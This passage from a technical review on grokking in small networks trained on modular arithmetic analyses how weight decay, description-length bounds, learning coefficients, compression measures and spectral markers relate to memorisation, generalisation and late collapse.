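Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2025) report a collapse near this value in *NeuralGrok*. Their two-layer transformers learned modular arithmetic at λ = 0.001, but at λ = 0.01 they neither memorised nor generalised. Verma's networks collapsed only at a weight decay hundreds of times higher. If Zhou and colleagues included the penalty in the loss, that could explain most of the difference. The match with 0.011 may still be a coincidence, because their networks were a different size and might need a different norm to represent the rule.

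### From small parameters to identical attention heads

Verma's main sign of collapse at λ = 10 is that all attention heads have identical patterns. Verma calls the link between minimum complexity and such patterns empirical, and Theorem B1 does not prove this link, even for a network with the lowest penalised loss.

At λ = 10, the squared norm of such a network is at most 0.915, but this limit does not force attention to be even. In Verma's small transformer, normalisation gives the inputs to an attention head a squared length of 128, if the normalisation layer's scaling factors stay at 1 and are exempt from the penalty. With the usual scaling for heads of this size, a single head whose weights had a squared norm of 0.915 could produce attention scores of up to about 15. A difference of 15 between two scores makes one attention weight about three million times the other.

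*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) offers a more direct route to even attention. A head's scores depend on the product of its key and query matrices. The paper proves that, at any local minimum, penalising the squared size of two multiplied matrices has the same effect as penalising the sum of the product's singular values, which measure how strongly the product acts along its independent directions.

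In a linear network with one hidden layer and standardised inputs, a direction that the data support with strength s settles at s − λ and disappears once λ reaches s. This is the case κ = 2. With a single matrix, where κ = 1, every direction would shrink to s/(1 + λ) but not disappear. Kobayashi and colleagues confirmed the κ = 2 pattern with two 5 × 5 matrices, finding that the singular values of their product fell linearly to zero as the penalty grew.

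If all the directions in a key–query product vanish, every score is zero and the head spreads its attention evenly. If this happens in every head, all the heads have the same attention pattern. Unlike the limit from Theorem B1, this mechanism predicts exactly even attention at a finite penalty, and it applies to matrices that normalisation does not protect.

The calculation does not give a threshold for a transformer, because the strength of support for each direction changes as the other layers learn. It also assumes that the penalty is part of the loss, whereas AdamW uses decoupled decay. But Kobayashi and colleagues found that weight decay also reduced the number of active directions in the attention products of language and vision models, including when the decay was decoupled.

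A network with uniform attention may still have the rule. Verma cites work by Yıldırım in which a transformer built with uniform attention and trained without weight decay bypasses the grokking delay on modular arithmetic. A network could lose its attention patterns at one weight decay and its ability to fit the training data at a higher one.

One could separate these possibilities by training networks at closely spaced weight decays between 2 and 10 and recording the training loss and the singular values of the key–query products. If the singular values reached zero while the training loss stayed low, the heads would be identical only because their attention patterns had disappeared. If the training loss rose to about 4.57 at the same weight decay at which the singular values reached zero, the whole network would have collapsed.

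## When choosing the simplest predictor gives good predictions

If the penalty is strong enough, training chooses the simplest predictor, even if it is a network that gives all 97 answers the same probability. Simplicity is still useful because it limits how much worse a predictor can do on new examples than on its training examples. So a predictor that is simple and also fits its training data is likely to be right about new examples.

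### The Occam bound

Suppose we fix a language for describing predictors in bits, then draw m training examples independently at random. Choose a small probability δ of being wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(bits × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)].

Each error is the share of answers that are wrong, and the test error is the expected share on new draws from the same source. Grünwald and Langford (2004) state this result as the Occam's razor bound in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*.

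The proof starts with a single predictor chosen before the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its test error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²). To cover all predictors at once, the proof allows each predictor with a b-bit description a failure probability of δ/2^b. If no description is the beginning of another, the values of 1/2^b add up to at most 1, so the total chance of failure is at most δ. Setting e^(−2mt²) equal to δ/2^b and solving for t gives the bound. The bound allows a larger gap between test and training error for longer descriptions because there are more of them, and among many predictors, one can easily fit the training data by luck.

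For half of the addition table modulo 97, m is 4,704. If we assume that the rule takes 500 bits and set δ = 0.05, the three kinds of solution compare as follows.

| Predictor | Bits | Training error | Largest gap to test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 7 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| A rule for addition | 500 | 0 | 0.19 |
| A table of the training answers | 31,000 | 0 | 1.5 |

The constant answer has a small gap, but it is as bad on new sums as on the training sums. The table has a perfect training score, but its gap of 1.5 guarantees nothing, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Only the rule has both a low training error and a useful bound. In a language with a remainder operation, the rule could be written as the text "(a+b)%97", which takes 64 bits instead of 500 and gives a gap of 0.07.

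When the bound is above 1, a predictor's length gives us no reason to trust it, though the predictor may still do well. For m = 4,704, the bound is below 1 only for predictors shorter than about 13,600 bits, or 2.9 bits per training example. Storing an answer takes 6.6 bits when there are 97 possible answers, so the bound for a stored table is above 1. Fewer possible answers would not make the bound useful for a stored table, because with k answers the gap it allows is at least √(ln k / 2), which is always more than 1 − 1/k, the error of random guessing.

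### How the training examples are drawn

Experiments on modular addition break the assumption of independent draws. Cullen and colleagues, for example, draw their training pairs without replacement and, like other researchers, test on the remaining pairs.

Hoeffding's inequality also holds for random draws without replacement, but it then bounds the error over the whole table. A predictor with no training errors makes all its mistakes on the held-out half, where its error rate can be twice as high as over the whole table. The bound on the 500-bit rule's error therefore rises from 0.19 to about 0.39.

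The bound can't be repaired this way if the test examples come from a different source than the training examples. For example, if we trained only on sums with *a* below 50 and tested on the rest, a short rule could get every training sum right and every test sum wrong.

We also have to fix the language before seeing the data. Otherwise we could invent a language in which one particular table of 4,704 answers has a one-bit name, and the bound would seem to guarantee that this table works on new sums.

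### Two-part description length

The minimum description length principle measures fit and complexity, both in bits, and selects the predictor with the lowest total. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain it in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* with an example in which Alice and Bob both know the inputs and Alice wants to send Bob the answers. With a two-part code, she first sends a predictor and then whatever Bob still needs to work out the answers.

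Sending the 4,704 answers one by one takes about 31,000 bits. A memorising table also takes 31,000 bits, all in the first part, so it compresses nothing, as DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*. A collapsed network that gives every answer the same probability takes almost no bits to describe, but Alice still needs the full 31,000 bits in the second part. The rule needs only 500 bits in total.

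For questions with two possible answers, the second part can simply be a list of the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor gets k of the m training answers wrong, there are C(m, k) possible lists, so the total is

bits + log₂ C(m, k).

### When the standard penalty is too weak

This total can favour a bad predictor however much data there is. Suppose the best simple rule for 4,704 yes-or-no questions is wrong 10% of the time. Listing its mistakes takes about H(0.1) × 4,704 = 2,206 bits, where

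H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

Now add infinitely many worse predictors, each wrong 25% of the time, with independent mistakes. The chance that a given one answers all 4,704 training questions correctly is 0.75^4704. Alice would have to search through about 1/0.75^4704 of them to find one that does, and giving its position in the list takes about 4,704 × log₂(1/0.75) = 1,952 bits. It has no training mistakes to list, so its total is lower than the good rule's, but it will be wrong on 25% of new questions. More data doesn't help, because both totals grow in proportion to m.

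Grünwald and Langford proved that this kind of failure can happen. Their bad predictors are always right on easy questions and guess at random on hard ones, and the resulting error can approach H(q)/2, where q is the error of the best simple rule. For q = 0.1, that is 0.23.

Zhu and Srebro worked out exactly how bad the result can be, and for other penalties too. Their rule, introduced in the previous section, minimises

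λ × bits + log₂ C(m, k).

The standard penalty is λ = 1. This λ is weighed against the total loss on all m answers, while the penalised cost J uses the average loss, so this λ is m times the one in J.

For λ up to 1, the worst possible error after unlimited data is

1 − 2^(−H(q)/λ).

With λ = 1 and q = 0.1, this is 1 − 2^(−0.469), or about 0.28. The formula comes from the comparison above. For each training example, a lucky predictor with true error e costs λ log₂(1/(1 − e)) bits and the good rule costs H(q) bits, so the lucky one wins as long as e is below this limit. Zhu and Srebro also proved that nothing worse can happen. For λ above 1, the lucky predictor may keep a few training errors, and their formula is longer. It gives these values for q = 0.1:

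| Penalty λ | Worst error with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| Shrinking to 0 | Up to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| Growing with m, but more slowly than m/log m | 0.10 |
| More than 10m | Up to 0.50 |

The penalty therefore has to grow with the amount of data, for example in proportion to √m, but not too fast. If it exceeds 10m, description length outweighs any gain in fit, as in Theorem B1.

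Ordinary label noise does not cause the failure at λ = 1. If every answer has the same chance of being flipped, whatever the input, the error approaches that of the best rule as the amount of data grows, although no single number of examples is enough for every problem. In Zhu and Srebro's construction, the good rule ignores information in the input that predicts its mistakes. A majority vote among the bad predictors would use that information and almost always be right.

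### Memorisation and collapse

If the penalty on complexity is too weak, the selected predictor fits the training data by luck, much as a network memorises under weak weight decay. The selected predictor does not depend on the data when the penalty is too strong, like a collapsed network.

When the training answers contain no errors, the penalty can be too strong but not too weak. If a short rule fits perfectly, q and H(q) are both zero, and the worst error with unlimited data is zero at any fixed positive λ. With a penalty above 10m, however, the selected predictor can still be no better than guessing.

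Zhu and Srebro's theorem therefore gives no reason to expect memorising when weight decay is weak and the addition table has no errors. The same is true of the three-candidate model when the training losses are equal. The theorem also assumes that the learner always finds the predictor with the lowest total, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

### A Bayesian cost for each solution

A network's parameters are real numbers, so writing them out exactly could take infinitely many digits. But they need only enough precision to keep the predictions nearly the same, and some solutions need much less precision than others.

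Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function, measures this tolerance. The basin around a solution is the set of nearby parameter settings with similar loss. Within it, the volume of settings whose expected loss is within ε of the solution's shrinks roughly as ε^ℓ when ε becomes small. The exponent ℓ is the local learning coefficient. A low ℓ means a large volume of settings works almost equally well.

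*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connected this coefficient to two-part codes. In its code, solutions with a larger volume get shorter descriptions, and the tolerance ε is proportional to 1/m because m examples cannot justify finer distinctions. The description then takes about ℓ ln m nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If a model has d parameters that all matter independently, ℓ is d/2, so each parameter takes ½ ln m nats.

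The Bayesian approach leads to the same quantity. Start with a prior, a probability distribution over parameter settings, and update it on the training data to get the posterior. The share of the posterior inside a basin is proportional to e^(−F), where F, the basin's free energy, is approximately

F ≈ mL + ℓ ln m.

Dividing by m gives L + (ln m / m)ℓ, which has the same form as the penalised cost J. But here the number of examples determines the coefficient on complexity, so nobody has to choose it. For m = 4,704, it is about 0.0018.

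Suppose two basins have coefficients that differ by 50. The simpler one then has an advantage of 50 × ln 4,704, or about 423 nats. This is 0.09 for each of the 4,704 examples, so the simpler basin has the larger share of the posterior unless its average loss is more than 0.09 higher. A network that gives every right answer a probability of 91% has a loss of about 0.09. With ten times as many examples, the simpler basin's average loss could be only 0.011 higher, so simplicity makes up for less of a difference in fit as the data grow.

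### From posterior preference to training time

Cullen and colleagues used this theory to explain grokking as a move from a memorising basin with a high coefficient to a generalising basin with a low one. They studied networks with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs, and derived formulas for both basins.

The formulas do not support that order. For addition modulo 53 with 1,024 hidden units, they give a memorising coefficient between about 2,800 and 27,100 and a generalising coefficient of about 80,900. One likely reason is that the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen and counts only the output layer, while the generalising formula counts both. Cullen and colleagues call the generalising value a generic reference and say it would be lower if the network effectively used fewer distinct hidden units. The network would have to use fewer than about 340 units for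 the generalising value to fall below the top of the memorising range.

Their measurements fit the explanation better. They trained 100 networks on addition modulo 53 and estimated the coefficient during training, using only the training data. It rose to a peak, then declined as test accuracy climbed. These estimates support a fall in complexity, but their scale is uncertain, so they can't confirm the values from the formulas.

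None of this predicts when the switch happens. The posterior describes how probable each basin is, but a training run can stay in an improbable basin for a long time. Cullen and colleagues connect the posterior to training by noting that gradient descent with noisy batches can behave approximately like random sampling from it. They study the timing only by experiment, where higher learning rates shortened the memorising phase and lowered the peak coefficient. They call their account of this result "an interpretive connection rather than a direct derivation".

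Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether free energy predicts the delay. The hypothesis came from chemistry, where reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, and 168 grokked. Among these, the logarithm of the delay varied with the change in free energy in the expected direction, but the fitted line explained little of the variation. A second test, on 60 very small networks that learn to represent features, was inconclusive because the direction of the trend depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions.

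The weak result is unsurprising. In chemistry, the rate of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between two states, and their energy difference does not determine that height. Lakkapragada lists a way to estimate the barrier as future work.

A side experiment also shows why we should compare coefficients only within one architecture. On a sine-wave task, a wide network that memorised had a lower coefficient than a much smaller model that generalised, because the wide network had many redundant parameters.

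### Complexity measured by compression

The size of a trained network's compressed file is an upper limit on the length of the network's shortest description. Ordinary compression programs give a loose limit, because most of the digits in a network's parameters are noise left over from random initialisation and training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore removed as much of the noise as they could before compressing.

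Their method drops the weakest directions of each weight matrix, then rounds the remaining numbers to a grid. If the training loss changes by less than a set tolerance, they compress the result with the program bzip2. They search over the number of dropped directions and the grid spacing to look for the smallest file. The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than with plain compression.

They applied this to transformers trained on four operations modulo 113. The compressed size rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Networks trained without regularisation memorised but never generalised, and their compressed size stayed large. In the main experiments, the networks that generalised were trained with weight decay, random noise added to their weights, and a penalty that favours matrices with few active directions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of weight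 decay.

The main results allow the loss to change by up to 1. This tolerance is generous, since a network that was certain of every answer could end up giving the right answer a probability of only about 37%. The rise and fall also appeared with other tolerances, but the method of simplification matters more. When DeMoss and colleagues used only rounding, the pattern was no longer clear for networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction. With plain compression, the size hardly changed during training.

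DeMoss and colleagues trained on 20% of the addition table, or about 2,550 pairs. With that much data, the Occam bound falls below 1 only if a network compresses to a file of about 900 bytes or less, and none of their networks did. Their measurements show that generalising networks are simpler than memorising ones, but not that they are simple enough for the bound to give a guarantee.

In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a different method. They rounded each weight to a few bits, split the bits into small square blocks, and looked up how often very small computer programs produce each block. A block counts as simple if many of these programs produce it.

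In a grokking run modulo 97, this estimate stayed high during memorisation. The validation loss, measured on held-out examples, dropped to zero after about 1,000 epochs, and only then did the estimate begin a continuing fall. In a network that overfitted pictures of clothing, the estimate rose as the overfitting began. Because it fell so late in the grokking run, the estimate confirms that a network has become simpler but may not predict that it is about to generalise. Compression with gzip, another standard program, did not track learning in these tests.

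*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) also reports that geometric and compression-based measures of complexity fall together when networks grok modular arithmetic. The paper presents the trade-off between fit and complexity as a hypothesis about transformers and does not claim to prove it for gradient descent.

These measures also agree outside grokking. Urdshals and colleagues found that Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, tended to be harder to compress when their estimated learning coefficients were higher. When the models were compressed by rounding their weights, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

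Yang and colleagues measure a network's complexity without describing its parameters. In their method, Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks. Alice sends Bob the answers in blocks, using the network's current predictions to shorten each block, and after each block they both train on everything sent so far. The complexity is the number of bits she sends beyond what the fully trained network would need for the same answers. On two standard sets of small photographs, this measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance.

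For modular addition, this measure would depend on how long Alice and Bob train after each block. If they stopped while the network was still memorising, the earlier answers would not help with the next block, and the total would be at least about 31,000 bits. If they waited for the network to grok, the later blocks would add almost no bits.

### Parameter norm as a substitute for description length

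Weight decay penalises the squared parameter norm, which corresponds to description length under a particular code. Suppose Alice rounds each parameter to a fixed grid and uses shorter codes for values near zero, following a bell curve with variance s². Describing a network with parameters θ then takes ‖θ‖²/(2s²) nats, plus a constant that is the same for all networks of that shape. Adding the code length of the answers and dividing by m gives the penalised cost J with λ = 1/(ms²), plus the constant divided by m.

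The code is valid but often longer than necessary. It uses about 2.7 million bits, excluding the constant, to describe Verma's network at λ = 1 (norm 28.4), although the rule the network learned fits in a very short program.

The waste comes from penalising each parameter separately. A 128 × 128 matrix in which every entry is 0.1 has the same norm as one in which each entry is randomly 0.1 or −0.1. The first takes a few dozen bits to describe, while the second takes about 16,400, one for each random sign.

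DeMoss and colleagues add that the norm doesn't measure precision. A parameter of size up to r, stored in steps of g, can hold about log₂(r/g) bits. Halving r removes one bit per parameter, but halving g restores it. They found that networks do store information at such fine precision, so weight decay alone does not guarantee a simple network. Adding noise to the weights during training limits the precision directly.

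The norm can also change without changing the function, for example when the weights before a normalisation layer are rescaled. The local learning coefficient avoids this problem because it stays the same under smooth reparameterisation, but it is much harder to estimate.

The norm works better for ranking solutions within one architecture. In the experiments already described, it rose with the number of memorised examples, as the number of bits does. It also usually fell before networks generalised, though not in the runs without weight decay.

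Kataria suggests looking for a description-length argument that predicts the weight decay at which networks start to generalise. Such an argument would need to convert squared norm to bits. The bell-curve code provides this conversion, but it depends on s², which sets λ and can be chosen freely. The free energy has no free choice, but it penalises the learning coefficient instead of the norm. Neither can predict that weight decay until someone measures how the norms of memorising and generalising networks relate to their description lengths.

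## Generalisation without weight decay, and late collapse

At λ = 0 only the training loss matters, so under Theorem A1 the memorising solution wins, or ties with the generalising one if both fit equally well. Yet some networks memorise first and generalise later without any weight decay, as in the division run of Power and colleagues. Others generalise and then, much later, lose much of their test accuracy, with the same training data and weight decay throughout. The three-candidate model predicts neither change. Verma does not claim that generalising requires weight decay, but nothing else in the model could cause it.

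### A theorem that guarantees grokking at λ = 0

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove that a simple model can grok without weight decay. The model has to separate two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Each example has one core feature, εy, which reveals the class but is small, and d nuisance features z, which are random numbers unrelated to the class. The output is

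uv(εy) + w·z = cy + w·z,

where training adjusts u, v and the nuisance weights w. The core coefficient c = εuv is 1 for a model that has learned the rule perfectly, and w is then zero.

With almost as many nuisance features as examples, w can fit nearly all the training labels through chance correlations. It does so quickly, while c grows slowly because ε is small. Once w has settled, c approximately follows

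dc/dt = 2ε(1 − d/n)c(1 − c) − 2λc,

where n is the number of examples. The factor 1 − d/n is the share of the squared error that the nuisance features cannot remove, and this leftover error makes c grow. In the growth model of Pracher and colleagues, weight decay had to maintain such an error. Here it persists at λ = 0 because there are too few nuisance features to fit everything.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

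- Training follows gradient flow on the squared error.
- There are fewer nuisance features than examples, and n − d grows without limit as n grows.
- The signal ε is small compared with 1 − d/n.
- u and v start equal and nonzero, with c between 0 and 1.
- λ is at most of the same order as ε(1 − d/n), and may be zero.

The chance that the result holds approaches 1 as n grows. In one of Gning and Dohmatob's experiments, n was 400 and d was 360. For these proportions, the theory says that the nuisance features alone soon classify about 99.9% of the training examples correctly, while test accuracy is still close to 50%. Test accuracy reaches 95% only when c reaches 0.83. With ε = 0.01 and c starting at 0.01, their formula gives these times:

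| Weight decay λ | Time until test accuracy reaches 95% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,100 |
| 0.0001 | 3,900 |
| 0.00015 | 4,800 |
| 0.0002 | Never |

Weight decay therefore lengthens the delay in this model, and above λ = 0.00017 it prevents the model from reaching the target. In the ridge regression of Xu, Vardi and Safran, stronger weight decay shortened the delay, because it had to shrink the weights along directions that the training data left free. Gning and Dohmatob's assumptions rule out such directions.

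That makes the theorem hard to apply to modular addition. A transformer can memorise all of the half of the data it trains on, which corresponds to d > n. If the signal is also weak, the nuisance features fit every label, no error remains to drive c, and test accuracy stays at chance. The theorem also assumes the core feature is available from the start, whereas a network has to discover its rule. Gning and Dohmatob name this harder problem, learning the feature, as the next step.

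Verma's ordering of the losses does not hold in this model either. The nuisance solution has a higher training loss than the rule, so the training loss alone is enough to select the rule. The theorem explains why this selection takes so long.

### From lazy to rich training

Large initial weights can also delay generalisation. Suppose the chain of two weights with output w₁w₂ has to output 1. If the weights start at 10 and 0, raising the second to about 0.1 is enough, and the strength of the feature, w₁² + w₂², stays near 100. If they start at 0.1 and 0, both have to grow to about 1, and the strength rises 200-fold. Researchers call the first kind of training lazy, because the network fits its data with nearly fixed features, and the second kind rich.

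Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute grokking to a network that starts lazily and learns features later. They give three conditions, and weight decay is not one of them. The network must start in the lazy regime, and the strongest directions of its initial neural tangent kernel must match the task poorly. The dataset must also be large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together. *Position* (2025) reports that Kumar and colleagues removed the delay in generalisation in several settings by making the initial weights smaller or the target outputs larger.

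In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a three-layer network without weight decay on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, starting from eight times the usual initial weights. Training accuracy levelled off between updates 10,000 and 100,000. Test accuracy then rose and peaked around update 1,000,000, while the parameter norm kept growing.

Transformers trained on modular addition have generalised less readily without weight decay. Yongzhong Xu's runs at λ = 0 never generalised, and Nanda and colleagues report that removing weight decay prevented grokking in their one-layer transformer. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, produced grokking in all three of their seeds, so weight decay is not the only regulariser that works.

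### When the scores outgrow the arithmetic

Some failures at λ = 0 may come from rounding. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026) describes work by Prieto and colleagues (2025) on what they call softmax collapse. Under cross-entropy without weight decay, a network's scores can keep growing after it has fitted its training data, until the calculation of the probabilities breaks down.

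In the common 32-bit number format, adding anything below about 0.00000006 to 1 leaves it at 1. Once the right answer's score leads every other score by as little as about 17, the computer can round its probability to exactly 1 and the example's loss to exactly zero. Learning from that example may then stall, even if further training would have led to the rule. Prieto and colleagues proposed replacing the softmax with StableMax, which remains stable as the scores grow.

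If this is why a network stays at the memorising solution, weight decay helps by keeping the scores within range, and the failure at λ = 0 is not evidence of which solution training favours. This explanation cannot account for the digit experiment, because Prakash and Martin used squared error and 64-bit numbers there.

### Removing the delay by changing the architecture

Yildirim built a transformer that keeps every score between −10 and 10 by rescaling its internal vectors to length 1 after every step and doing the same to the weights of the output layer. On addition modulo 113, with 30% of the pairs for training and ten seeds, a standard transformer took 54,160 epochs on average to generalise. The bounded network took 2,400 epochs with λ = 1 and 2,480 with λ = 0, and its training and test accuracy rose together. At a higher learning rate, weight decay slowed the bounded network from 820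 epochs to 1,560.

Fixing the attention at equal weights for all three input symbols removed the delay, even in a standard transformer, whereas bounding the output layer alone did not. The standard transformer in the attention experiment was trained with weight decay (λ = 1), although Verma describes the experiment as one without it. Only some of the bounded networks combined uniform attention with λ = 0.

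Truong and colleagues see these results as support for their delay law, reasoning that a network that cannot use large magnitudes has no gap in norm to close and therefore no delay. This is an interpretation, because the design bounds the network's internal vectors but not most of its parameters.

The same design failed on a different task, combining permutations of five objects. All ten bounded networks memorised the training set but stayed near chance on the test set for 100,000 epochs, with or without weight decay, while eight of ten standard transformers generalised. Yildirim concludes that the constraint helps when it suits the structure of the task. A sphere suits the circular rule for addition, but the known solutions for permutations have a different structure. In these experiments, the architecture determined whether the network generalised, and weight decay mostly affected the speed.

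### The reply from implicit regularisation

Defenders of the competition account can answer that gradient descent already tends towards small or simple solutions, and that weight decay only adds to this tendency. The clearest example is linear regression, where, even without weight decay, gradient descent started from zero reaches the smallest solution that fits the data.

The reply is strongest for cross-entropy, because as the scores keep growing, the parameters can drift towards the direction with the largest margin for its norm. The margin is the right answer's score minus the next highest score. A solution with a large margin for its norm is also an efficient circuit in the sense of Varma and colleagues, so gradient descent would favour the same solutions as weight decay. Yildirim cites a theoretical result by Morwani and colleagues that pressure towards large margins produces the structured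 circuits found in networks that have learned modular addition.

The reply also explains why grokking without weight decay is so slow. A single weight w with loss e^(−w) is a simple stand-in for cross-entropy on an example the model already classifies correctly. Gradient flow from w = 0 gives w = ln(1 + t), so w takes about 22,000 times as long to reach 20 as to reach 10. Boursier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the transition came much later and less sharply without weight decay. On this view, the transformers that never generalised at λ = 0 needed far longer runs.

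Some experiments fit this view. Manir and Rupa found that five configurations with different architectures, activations and optimisers grokked at a similar typical parameter size, 0.022 with a spread of 0.003. Changing the activation made the network reach that size 6.9 times faster but did not change the size. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), all three unmodified runs grokked, but none of the three with a frozen parameter norm or the three with frozen weight decay did. The frozen-norm result conflicts with *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, where networks with a fixed norm did generalise, at a speed that depended on the norm. Longer runs might reconcile the two results.

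Other evidence limits how far the reply applies. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that some jumps in generalisation come with a rapid increase in the norm, and concludes that the norm's causal role is unclear. Under cross-entropy, a growing norm is consistent with the reply, since the margin can grow faster than the norm. Under squared error, the outputs have fixed targets, so enlarging them past those targets does not reduce the loss. The digit network used squared error, and its norm grew throughout. Gning and Dohmatob's model has only one perfect fit, so a preference among fitted solutions plays no role there.

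The reply is testable only if its measure of simplicity is chosen before the experiment. If the measure is parameter norm at equal output, one could save a network trained at λ = 0 while it memorises and again after it generalises, scale both versions to the same average training score, and compare their norms. The reply would be wrong for that measure if the later version regularly had the larger norm. A second test is to take a network that already has the rule and continue training it at λ = 0. If gradient descent is biased towards the rule, the network should keep it.

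### Accuracy lost long after grokking

Prakash and Martin's digit experiment amounts to the second test. They continued the run to 10 million updates, ten times as many as it took to reach the best test accuracy. Test accuracy fell to about 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect. They call this anti-grokking. Unlike ungrokking, it happened without removing any training examples.

Prakash and Martin saw a similar decline in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Its test accuracy averaged 97% across checkpoints from the successful phase and 68% afterwards. They describe both declines as a collapse back to chance, but chance is 10% for digits and 0.9% for addition. Their published settings for the addition run do not give the weight decay value, so only the digit run clearly shows a network losing its generalisation at λ = 0.

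That result is a problem for the reply from implicit regularisation. The network had found a solution that generalised, and gradient descent alone took it to a worse one with a larger parameter norm. In a variant with rescaled weights, the average norm was 17.5 before grokking, 16.8 during it and 27.6 after the decline. Defenders of the reply could answer that AdamW's rescaled steps, rather than gradient descent itself, moved the network away from the better solution. Repeating the run with plain gradient descent would test that.

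Theorem A1 favours the memorising solution at λ = 0, so a return to memorising would be consistent with it, but the theorem doesn't explain the earlier switch to generalising. The addition network also did not simply return to its starting point. After the decline, the same frequencies still dominated its average scores, and the strongest had about 48 times as much power as at the peak. But those frequencies no longer stood out clearly from the rest in the layers that encode the numbers and read out the answers. Apparently the rule was still present, but other large components interfered with it.

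### What the spectral markers detect

Prakash and Martin look for signs of the decline in the weights alone. They shuffle the entries of a weight matrix W, which destroys any pattern but keeps the values, and then calculate the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, where N is the number of rows. If the entries behave like ordinary random numbers with variance σ², nearly all the eigenvalues of a matrix with M columns lie below

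σ²(1 + √(M/N))².

An eigenvalue well above this edge is a correlation trap. For a 200 × 200 matrix the edge is 4σ², and a single weight creates a trap if its size exceeds about 28 standard deviations. Traps therefore indicate a few unusually large weights. The second marker, α, describes how quickly the eigenvalues of the unshuffled matrix become rarer as they get larger. Their theory puts the best value at 2.

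| Measure | Before grokking | Near the best test accuracy | After the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, traps in first layer, λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Digits, traps in first layer, λ = 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Digits, average α, λ = 0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Addition, traps per matrix | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Addition, average α | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

The traps separate the phases well, but the exponent does not, because after the decline it is low for digits and high for addition, where it is nearly the same as before grokking.

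It is less clear whether traps cause the decline. In a follow-up, Prakash and Martin (2026) replaced individual traps with random vectors (*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*). In the digit network, one replacement weakened a strong bias towards answering "5". But most replacements lowered test accuracy further or had little effect, and traps usually came back when training continued.

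Weight decay made the decline milder. With λ = 0.01, the digit network's test accuracy fell slightly after its peak and then stayed near that peak for a long time. At a learning rate of 0.0005, decay alone shrinks a weight by a factor of e every 200,000 updates, so even this weak setting could restrain large weights over 10 million updates. The follow-up also reports a late decline in a language-model-style transformer with λ = 0.001, but decay alone would have shrunk a weight by only 14% over that entire run, so the result is weak evidence on whether effective weight decay prevents the problem. The follow-up describes the pattern as stable across seeds but does not report how many seeds declined.

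### Verma's 20,000-epoch runs

Verma's long runs on addition modulo 97 used much stronger weight decay, with five seeds at each of four values. Each run lasted 20,000 epochs, or about 200,000 updates.

| Weight decay λ | Seeds that kept their test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 5 |
| 1.0 | 3 of 5 |
| 2.0 | 4 of 5 |

Verma concludes that whether a run loses the rule depends on the seed, and that these losses are concentrated at higher weight decay. The first conclusion is safe, since most seeds at every value kept the rule. The second is based on four failures in 20 runs. If those failures were distributed at random, there would be a 28% chance that none occurred at λ = 0.1. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true retention rate as low as 48%, and three out of five with anything from 15% to 95%. Distinguishing a true rate of 95% from one of 65% would take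 roughly 30 seeds at each value.

Scoring each run only at its final epoch adds more uncertainty. Yildirim's standard transformers had temporary drops in test accuracy before they settled, and some of Verma's seeds also recovered from late declines. A run with low test accuracy at epoch 20,000 might have recovered by epoch 21,000.

The counts are compatible with the milder decline that Prakash and Martin saw with weight decay, since they compared λ = 0 with 0.01 and Verma's lowest value was 0.1. Weight decay could limit large weights at low values of λ and make training less stable at high ones, but nobody has tested the whole range on one network.

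The two declines may have different causes. In the run that Verma analysed most closely, with λ = 1, test accuracy ended at 46%. The exponent α had already dropped from 2.07 to 1.39 by epoch 500, around the time the network grokked, and stayed at about 1.5 or below afterwards, so it was not a specific early sign of the decline. Verma tracked α but not the traps, which are the better marker in Prakash and Martin's data. Counting the traps in Verma's saved networks would be an easy next step.

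### Late collapse and collapse from strong weight decay

Late collapse is different from the collapse at λ = 10, although both end in poor test accuracy. Under very strong weight decay, a network can end at the collapsed solution without ever learning the rule. In late collapse, Prakash and Martin's networks learned the rule first, continued to fit every training example after losing test accuracy, and had unusually large weights. Reducing weight decay should help with the collapse at λ = 10 but would probably make late collapse worse.

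Attention patterns do not distinguish the two, because the heads were also nearly identical at the end of Verma's declining run, with an average similarity of about 0.99. Accuracy is more informative. 46% is about 45 times the chance level for addition modulo 97, so that network still had much of the rule.
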